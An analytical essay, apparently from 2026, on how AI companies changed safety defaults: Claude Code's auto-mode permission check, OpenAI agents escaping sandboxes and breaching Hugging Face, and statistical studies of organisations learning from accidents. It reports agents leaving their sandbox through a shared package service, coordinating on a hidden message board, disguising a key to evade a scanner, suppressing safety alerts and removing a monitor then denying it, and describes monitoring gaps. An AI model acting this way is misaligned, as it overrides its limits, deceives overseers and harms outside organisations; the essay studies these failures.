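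Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports, as evidence for the change, that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. The approval rate alone proves little, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 per cent of prompts if 97 per cent of the commands were fine. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike the design, even if they see no danger in it.

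Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that in effect let the agent run any command, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Information Age cites an earlier Anthropic study in which about 20 per cent of new users approved everything automatically, rising to more than 40 per cent with experience.

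Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company and giving them coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

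Anthropic also reports how many commands only the check or only the tester stopped, and the rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Check stopped the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

These testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. The check and the testers together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the check.

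Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed level. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but the fall may partly be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to test each person.

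### What the comparison can support

Anthropic ran or commissioned all the studies and had a commercial interest in a favourable result. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (batches of code submitted for review), which makes the product more attractive. Enthusiastic programmers may be more likely to adopt the mode, so the figure does not establish that the mode caused the increase. The findings may still be right, and the testers' results are detailed enough to examine, but nobody outside Anthropic has published a repeat of the experiment.

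The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who might lose a year's customer records has more reason to read a prompt, and is more likely to recognise the name of the live database. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. To match the check, real developers would have to be more than six times as good as the testers at spotting danger, so only a very large difference in motivation would reverse the result.

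The experiment measured typical review, which is the right comparison for a default that millions of people might leave unchanged. That comparison doesn't suit a team that has trained its engineers to review commands, or someone who gets three requests a day and reads them all. Anthropic also didn't compare the check with a better way of asking for permission, such as prompting only for the few irreversible actions.

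The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode.

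This comparison is much weaker than the experiment, because auto mode was optional then and its users may have had different habits and work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode produced ten harmful sessions in every 10,000, and all were flagged, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the systems flagged 160 sessions in every 10,000 with manual approval and 400 with auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.25 and 2.5 per cent, almost exactly Anthropic's figures.

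Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on. But even with the checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so few were left for the check to stop.

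In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the check at first missed 12 per cent of a set of artificial attacks, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. The company warns against treating 7 per cent as the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Criticism and later incidents

Simon Willison, who had criticised Claude Fable 5's hidden limit, accepts the argument about fatigue and agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check is better than constant requests for permission. But he points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he asks for independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He had predicted a coding-agent security disaster in 2026 on the scale of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and hoped to be wrong.

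According to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way past the check in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, less than two weeks after the new default took effect. Blocking every attack in a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that a check will stop someone who keeps trying new attacks.

Willison raised a more basic objection in March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), where he asks for a sandbox by default, meaning fixed limits on the files and networks an agent can reach. A fixed limit applies every time, while an AI-based check may give different answers to similar questions. However, agents often need wider access to be useful, and each exception to the limits brings back some of the risk.

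Accidents have continued, but they are hard to use as evidence about the default. In July, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. In September a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes, despite instructions to leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* notes that the post has since disappeared. Neither report establishes whether the agent was asking for approval, running under the check or acting freely.

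Anthropic gives examples of accidents that the check prevented among its own staff. In one long session, the check stopped Claude when it tried to shut down processes and delete work, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic chose these examples and did not list any accidents the check missed, but they show that an agent can attempt something drastic during ordinary work. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also attempted drastic actions in tests in 2026.

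### Whether the old default was hazardous

Asking before each action looks like Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing until someone gives permission. That rule depends on people thinking before they give permission. If a user approves everything, the prompts only delay each action by a second or two, so for that user Anthropic replaced a hazardous default with a safer one.

The change made the default less safe for careful users. Anyone who would stop more than 89 per cent of dangerous commands was better protected by manual approval, and now has to switch back to it. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the kind of systems involved in the Replit and PocketOS losses.

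Vonk (2026), a programmer who had switched to auto mode by choice in June, observes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. The change directly affects these people. Users who had turned the checks off altogether were at greater risk, but they kept their setting unless they accepted an offer to switch. The new default could still help future users, who may never become annoyed enough to turn the checks off. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because permission prompts were driving its engineers to disable the checks.

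Agents that run for longer will also attempt more dangerous actions. In the experiment, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116. An agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the check let through as many as the testers did. A 25 per cent increase in output is far smaller than that, though a few very serious mistakes could matter more than the total number.

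The new default is probably safer than prompts as most people use them, but it may not be the safest default Anthropic could reasonably have chosen. Replit and Railway limited what a mistake could destroy, and that protection would still work when a check or a tired programmer let the wrong command through.

| | Replit's shared database | Railway's immediate deletion | Claude Code's approval prompts |
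|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard first documented | July 2025 at the latest | 13 April 2026 at the latest | August 2026 at the latest for Anthropic's measurements |
| First serious harm | July 2025 at the latest | 13 April 2026 at the latest | May–June 2026 at the latest, by Anthropic's grading |
| Change decided | By 20 July 2025 | Late April 2026 | By 7 August 2026 |
| Change took effect | From July 2025; some older apps still need their owners to act | Late April 2026 | 14 August 2026 on three plans; late October planned for most Claude apps |
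| Trigger | Accident | Accident | Measurement, with demand for fewer interruptions |

Testing is the best-documented trigger for Anthropic's change, since the company spent months on it and cited no accident. But Anthropic had introduced the optional version in March so that people could leave long tasks running, and Cursor made a similar change in May, which it said was meant to reduce permission prompts. Both companies had a commercial reason to stop asking users for permission. The test results probably gave Anthropic the confidence to make the change the default.

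Microsoft had also measured macro attacks, but it still took six years to change its default. Its change interrupted customers' work, whereas the change to Claude Code removed interruptions that many customers were already avoiding. The speed of the Claude Code change is therefore weak evidence that measurement can lead to a safer default that users do not want.

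## Test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Replit and Railway each changed a default within days of a customer's publicised loss. OpenAI had more than six weeks of warnings about its test environments before July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and nobody had told them to attack a real business.

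### What OpenAI left out of its tests

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well the model can hack, so that the company knows which safeguards to add. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the default settings in place when the agents took this test.

When customers use OpenAI's models, classifiers block dangerous requests, the model has standing instructions to stay within bounds, and in OpenAI's coding product a second model can review risky actions, much like the automated check in Claude Code. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without any of these protections. It also ran it without its monitors, which are AI systems that check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors already covered many of OpenAI's largest training runs and most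 of its employees' use of coding agents.

Switching off the classifiers made sense because testers cannot measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The same reason did not apply to the monitors, since watching a model does not lower its score. The computing power needed for monitoring may have mattered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models being watched. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of models and on major training runs, which it considered riskier.

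The remaining protection was the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in which an agent's commands run. Many sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service that it hosted internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credentials. Agents that were supposed to work alone could therefore leave files in a place they shared, and their isolation from each other and from the internet depended on Artifactory's security.

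### An earlier pause

OpenAI had already seen an agent get out of a sandbox. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. In one exercise, staff told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted them there. On another occasion, it disguised a login key to get the key past a security scanner.

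OpenAI stopped employees from using the model, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When engineers replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access.

These near misses led to a real change, but only for employees' use of that one model. ExploitGym continued without monitoring. OpenAI published its account of the episode on 20 July, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

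### Where each warning stopped

The trouble began in training on 12 May, when an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to get onto the internet.

People at OpenAI noticed parts of this three times before the attack, according to its August post and OpenAI's longer technical report:

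| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
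| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

The alert of 27 June is the most informative because the responders knew most of the relevant facts, including which test was responsible and how its agents were communicating. They probably gave the advice they did because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to act suspiciously, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. The run also continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it.

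In early July the staff competently fixed a security fault. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points and told the software's maker about the flaw. Rebuilding the service incidentally wiped the message board. But the agents were still looking for ways out, and within about a day of the restart they found another route to the internet and set up a new board.

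### The intrusion and its discovery

The agents tried to get the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They found login details that some of its users had accidentally made public, and combined these with previously unknown flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did some. Customers were using a version of GPT-5.6 Sol at the time.

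Most of the agents had found the hidden answer by cheating days earlier. They kept working because the published version of the test also checked how an agent had found the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra work gained them nothing.

The hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and those agents were more likely to join the board. Agents had no accepted way to give up on a task they could not finish.

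Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its responsibility while investigating a separate alert about unusual account activity, which its agents had set off on 19 July by attacking its internal systems too. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

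### Whether monitoring would have stopped it

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version of its monitors. The monitors would have alerted the security team about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the replay tested the monitors on the same incident OpenAI had used to make them better at recognising this sort of behaviour.

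An alert also has to lead to action. The 27 June alert reached people who investigated it and let the run continue. A faster alert would not have helped if they had given the same advice.

OpenAI's experiments suggest that leaving out its other protections also mattered. In preliminary tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they had the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI's action-reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the sessions it was tried on.

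### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first changes on 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym from running at all, cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory and, for a time, refused them any outgoing connection. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Over the next month it replaced the old defaults with stricter rules:

| | Before the attack | Rules announced by 26 August |
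|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes relied on a shared package service | Risky code runs in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control |
| Internet | Off for many tasks, but within reach through shared services | Approved destinations only; no direct or indirect access for high-risk work |
| Monitoring | Many training runs, but not the ExploitGym tests | Compulsory for training and tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
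| Stopping a run | On-call staff decided whether a stop was necessary | For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

In June, the run continued because nobody was sure whether to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rule, a run should be stopped in that situation, at least when the monitors classify an alert as severe. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

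OpenAI also slowed its training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August it extended compulsory monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, in response to a measurement rather than an accident. The changes of 20 July came before that finding, so the attack better explains them.

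### The September recurrence

On 20 September an agent in training was trying to work out who had written a blog post. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it got around the network restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitors flagged the event after about 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

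The monitoring therefore worked much better than in July, but stopping the run still took far longer than noticing the problem. OpenAI found more cases of the same kind, and the monitors had rated the seriousness of some of them too low. The 30-minute rule cannot help in such cases. Staff had also misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, they concluded that it had not reached the outside world, although its requests had gone out.

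OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It added two independent blocks on the route the agent had used, either of which should be enough to close it, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of the research environment. OpenAI had kept a few connected services for purposes such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them that gave some limited access to the internet. Some agents also escaped their virtual machines or found ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model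 training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower assurance than saying they could not get out.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced the resumption three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, together with a stricter default. Its most advanced models now train with no live internet access and use a stored copy of web material instead. Engadget notes that OpenAI will keep this arrangement until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that the company has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve. OpenAI now has to justify any internet access, whereas in the spring an agent's access had depended on what its task seemed to need.

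On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian health-services portal without permission and opened some private files. The authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI found the incident nearly eight weeks later, on 11 August, during a wider review of past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

### Agents that switched monitoring off

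OpenAI's new rules required monitoring but did not ensure that it stayed on. On 20 October the company disclosed that agents doing ordinary engineering work had disabled monitoring twice earlier that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains how.

On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employees' comments on Slack, and told it not to post anything there. The agent eventually applied this instruction to safety alerts and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its findings. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* dates a second case to 6 October. An Astra agent copying part of one program into another removed the monitor, despite instructions never to do so. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor,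 the agent denied it.

Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI had also seen several monitored agents launch new work with monitoring turned off. The company said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have been following instructions too literally, or they may tend to avoid monitoring. OpenAI plans further experiments to find out which explanation is right. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reports that OpenAI had not required this monitoring for weaker models, at the level of GPT-6 Luna.

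### Permission to run

OpenAI updated its action-reviewing model to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also announced that every category of work that agents run would need a safety case for its monitoring, and that an automatic system would terminate any work without a valid one.

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries, where an operator typically has to make the argument before starting operations.

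Suppose an engineer launches a thousand test runs and forgets to connect the monitor. Under the old default, the runs proceed and produce results as usual, so nobody has a reason to look for a problem. The new default ends the runs, and the engineer complains within the hour. It thus exposes the mistake quickly, as Saltzer and Schroeder's rule does, and stops the work when the protection fails, as automatic brakes stop a train.

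If the new system works, the rule would also end an agent's task when the agent removes its monitor. In both October cases, the work continued without effective monitoring.

The safety case has to cover every step from the monitor to a person who can act. The Slack agent's work would have passed a check that the monitor was running, because that monitor never stopped. One safety case may also cover a whole category of work, including runs unlike those it was written for. The system that terminates runs is also software, and an agent might find a way around it.

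In October, OpenAI was still planning to introduce safety cases. By 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described them as a process the company had introduced. It also set out a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The company said it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

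### Anthropic's tests and its pledge to pause

In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during hacking tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the models had broken into three real organisations and that the tests dated back to April. As at OpenAI, the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. In one case an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. That model did not need to break out of its environment, so the fault was more like the port that Fiat Chrysler left open in its cars than the breach of OpenAI's sandbox.

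Anthropic halted external hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused the riskier parts of the models' reinforcement learning for several weeks while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring.

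Six months earlier, Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing powerful models. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped a pledge to stop development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Under the revision, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

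The old pledge had made adequate safeguards a condition of continuing, as OpenAI's safety cases were later meant to do. The revision moved the default towards continuing. One defence of this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the condition is weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to skimp on safeguards.

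Anthropic's summer pauses show that it was still willing to stop some work without a pledge. They are weaker evidence of whether it would do so when stopping put it at a real disadvantage to competitors, because the pauses were partial, lasted weeks, and came at about the same time as OpenAI was slowing down. Anthropic also decided itself what to pause and when to resume. In its August post, it called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which would reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone.

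### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour, and they published 91 pages on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period starts on the day the tests resumed, after all three earlier warnings, so the public account of how staff handled those warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The company deserves some credit for including the warnings in its own report, which was the source for Axios' critical story, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

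The same two groups published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR has also agreed to review Anthropic's incidents.

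### Why the attack changed what the warnings had not

| | OpenAI's test environments | Anthropic's test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard first documented | Late May 2026, when a team observed it; 27 June at the latest | July 2026 at the latest |
| First serious harm | 11 July 2026 | Between April and July 2026 |
| Change decided | 20 July 2026 for isolation; by 18 August for compulsory monitoring; by 20 October for safety cases | By the end of August 2026 |
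| Change took effect | In stages from 20 July 2026; 1 October for training without live internet; by 18 November for safety cases | In stages by the end of August 2026; some environments still closed then |
| Trigger | Accident, with a measurement of Astra's abilities | Accident |

There is unusually good evidence that the accident prompted OpenAI to act. Its staff had already seen agents reach the internet, communicate in secret and take over an internal service, but had halted the hacking tests only once, for a few days in early July. OpenAI shut down the test within a day of learning of the attack. The hazard was much the same in June as in July, but by the time of the shutdown another company had suffered the damage and had already announced it.

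Each earlier problem also had an easier fix. OpenAI could repair Artifactory in two days, whereas the later changes delayed its research and used a lot of computing power. The repair let testing resume, much as the FAA's directive to pilots let the 737 MAX keep flying.

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", meaning evidence of a larger danger to come. The attack was the fourth warning about the same test environments and the first to become public.

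## Statistical evidence on learning from accidents

OpenAI shut down its hacking test only after an accident, but a single case cannot show whether accidents usually make organisations safer. Researchers have studied much larger samples, including thousands of rocket launches and coal mines, and several concluded that organisations learn from accidents. In 2017, however, two researchers showed that a common method in this field produces apparent evidence of learning even from random numbers.

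### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied attempts to put objects into orbit. Launch failures are expensive and hard to hide, and records cover every attempt since Sputnik 1 in October 1957. According to Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), which quotes the paper at length, the data run to March 2004 and include 4,663 launches by 36 organisations in nine countries, with 443 failures. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* gives 426 failures. Both figures are just under one launch in ten.

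Madsen and Desai measured an organisation's experience by counting its past successes and failures. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other factors, to see whether these totals predicted the result of the next launch. They also let older experience count for less and estimated how fast its value faded.

An organisation's own past failures and those of other organisations were both associated with a lower chance of future failure. Past successes had no detectable effect. After one year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, they would keep 56 per cent of the knowledge from a failure after five years, and less than 1 per cent from a success. Organisations also learned more from large failures than from small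 ones.

strategy+business summarises the result as showing that organisations with failures behind them were less likely to fail than those without any. Madsen and Desai make a narrower claim, which is that an organisation improves on its own earlier performance after failing. One that used to lose a rocket in every five launches might improve to one in six and still be far worse than a rival that loses one in 20.

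University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's example of two space shuttle flights. A piece of insulation broke off Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little investigation. When insulation broke off Columbia, the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died, and investigators recommended 29 changes.

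### Airlines and the variety of causes

The number of accidents may matter less for learning than how similar their causes are. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) examined 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types and measured the variety of each airline's recent causes as −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes of type i. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

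They counted only the previous three years, giving full weight to the latest year, two-thirds to the year before and one-third to the year before that. They also allowed for factors such as an airline's size, age, profits and the severity of its accidents.

Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them. The average was about four per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 0.88 fewer when Haunschild and Sullivan measured variety within single events, and 1.66 fewer when they measured it across all of an airline's recent events. The corresponding figure for the number of past events was only about 0.2.

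One airline executive described how accidents with varied causes can help an airline learn. Within a year, a pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked for a link and found that both the pilot and the crew had rushed because it emphasised leaving on time. If both accidents had been pilot errors, the airline might have blamed the pilots and stopped there. Haunschild and Sullivan found fewer pilot errors after accidents with varied causes, though they could not tell whether the airlines or the pilots had learned.

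The benefit of variety appeared mainly in airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the industry's cumulative mileage grew, which Haunschild and Sullivan interpret as learning from outside the airline. This is weak evidence that airlines learn from each other's accidents. Cumulative mileage can only grow, so the improvement could also reflect better technology, stricter regulation or anything else that got better over those years.

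Information about a hazard does not always lead another company to act. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that Air France had not made these changes.

### Coal mines and other companies' accidents

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, provides more direct evidence on learning from others. He studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that mines learned from their own disasters and from those elsewhere. A news release from BYU, his university, puts the sample at 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines, and gives the main estimates:

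| Event | Estimated effect on the chance of a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85 per cent lower for two years; back to normal after about five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7 per cent lower for one year |
| Fatal accident at another American mine | About 2.5 to 3 per cent lower |

The last effect is small in percentage terms but could prevent many more deaths because it applies to the whole industry. On average, a mine had a fatal accident once in 250 years, so cutting one mine's risk by 85 per cent for two years would prevent about 0.007 fatal accidents. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a cut of 2.5 per cent everywhere would prevent roughly one in a year. However, such a small change is harder to separate from the effects of other events in the industry at the time.

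The effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, which Madsen thinks was probably due to tighter regulation. The mines may therefore have been responding to new rules more than to news of the accident. The law that followed the Armagh collision likewise applied to railway companies that had never had such an accident.

Madsen was surprised that mines became as dangerous as before within five years of an accident. He suggests that staff turnover of 37 per cent a year partly explains this. If every employee were equally likely to leave, only about 10 per cent of those present at the accident would still be there after five years. The real share is probably higher, since new recruits tend to leave sooner than long-serving staff.

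### Learning that appears in random data

People who have watched organisations at work often reach less optimistic conclusions than these studies. Amy Edmondson, who studies management, asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but admitted treating 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy. This discourages people from reporting failures. In earlier research on hospital nurses, Tucker and Edmondson found that hospitals were not learning from everyday problems.

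In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) suggest that a statistical error may explain part of the disagreement. The standard method estimates the chance of failure from an organisation's running totals of past successes and past failures. Bennett and Snyder tested this method on simulated data in which every event had a 1 per cent chance of failing, whatever had happened before, so it should have found no evidence of learning.

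Bennett and Snyder simulated a series of 1,000 events in which the true risk of failure was always 1 per cent. Six of the events were failures, and each past failure appeared to cut the risk by about three percentage points. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and most of the results passed the usual test of statistical significance, though only about 5 per cent should have.

Their explanation involves grouping events by the number of failures that came before them, and it works with much smaller numbers too. Suppose that chance alone decides whether each of 12 launches fails, and that the fourth and the ninth do:

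| Earlier failures | Launches | Results in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 | Success, success, success, failure |
| 1 | 5–9 | Success, success, success, success, failure |
| 2 | 10–12 | Success, success, success |

Every group except the last must end with a failure, because a new group starts after each failure. The failure therefore comes when the group's total of past successes is highest. A line drawn through the results of such a group will slope upwards, as though each success had made failure more likely. The estimate for the whole series is in effect an average of these slopes, so it is positive whatever caused the failures.

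Past failures then appear to be protective. The true risk is constant, so if the model's predicted risk rises with each past success, it has to fall with each past failure, because the total of past failures is the only other variable that can offset the rise. In a simple linear version of the standard model fitted to these 12 launches, each past success appears, by chance, to raise the probability of failure by 21 percentage points and each past failure to lower it by 80.

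A second problem is that the usual thresholds for statistical significance are wrong here, because each result stays in a running total permanently and this makes the totals drift. Bennett and Snyder compare using these thresholds to checking whether water is boiling by reading a Fahrenheit thermometer against a Celsius chart.

They recommend counting only failures, and only those among a fixed number of recent events. When they tried this on random data, the estimated effect averaged zero, as it should. They also simulated organisations whose risk fell by one percentage point for each recent failure, and the new method recovered that figure.

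### Liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder then applied both methods to liver transplants in the United States. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died that day or the next, which happened in about 1 per cent of cases.

The standard method, applied to 41,704 transplants at 99 centres, produced an estimate that each past death lowered later patients' risk by about 0.17 percentage points, and the result was highly significant. But when Bennett and Snyder replaced the real deaths with random ones, which could not reflect any learning, the same method gave a larger reduction of about 0.35 points.

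Using the improved method on more than 111,000 transplants, the researchers found no direct evidence of learning. If the previous patient at a centre had died within a day, the next patient's risk of death was about 0.7 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly 70 per cent, although the estimate was imprecise. Deaths further back among the previous ten operations made no clear difference. A temporary problem at the centre, such as a shortage of experienced staff, could have contributed to both deaths, so the increase does not mean that one caused the other.

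This test is good at detecting quick learning but poor at detecting slow learning. Transplants at the same centre were on average less than nine days apart, so ten operations covered only about three months. The test should have detected a team becoming more careful after a death, but it might have missed a hospital spending a year choosing new equipment. A three-month test would also have missed the redesign of the 737 MAX software.

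### Which earlier results are in doubt

The study of rocket launches is the most exposed of the three to this problem, because Madsen and Desai used running totals of successes and failures. Their main finding, that failures help and successes do not, also resembles what the method tends to produce from random data. They gave older experience less weight, which may reduce the problem, and they found that success had no effect, whereas the simulations would predict a harmful one. Their result may still be right, but the published estimates are not strong evidence for it. The comparison of 89 and 34 per cent comes from the same model, so it is also doubtful.

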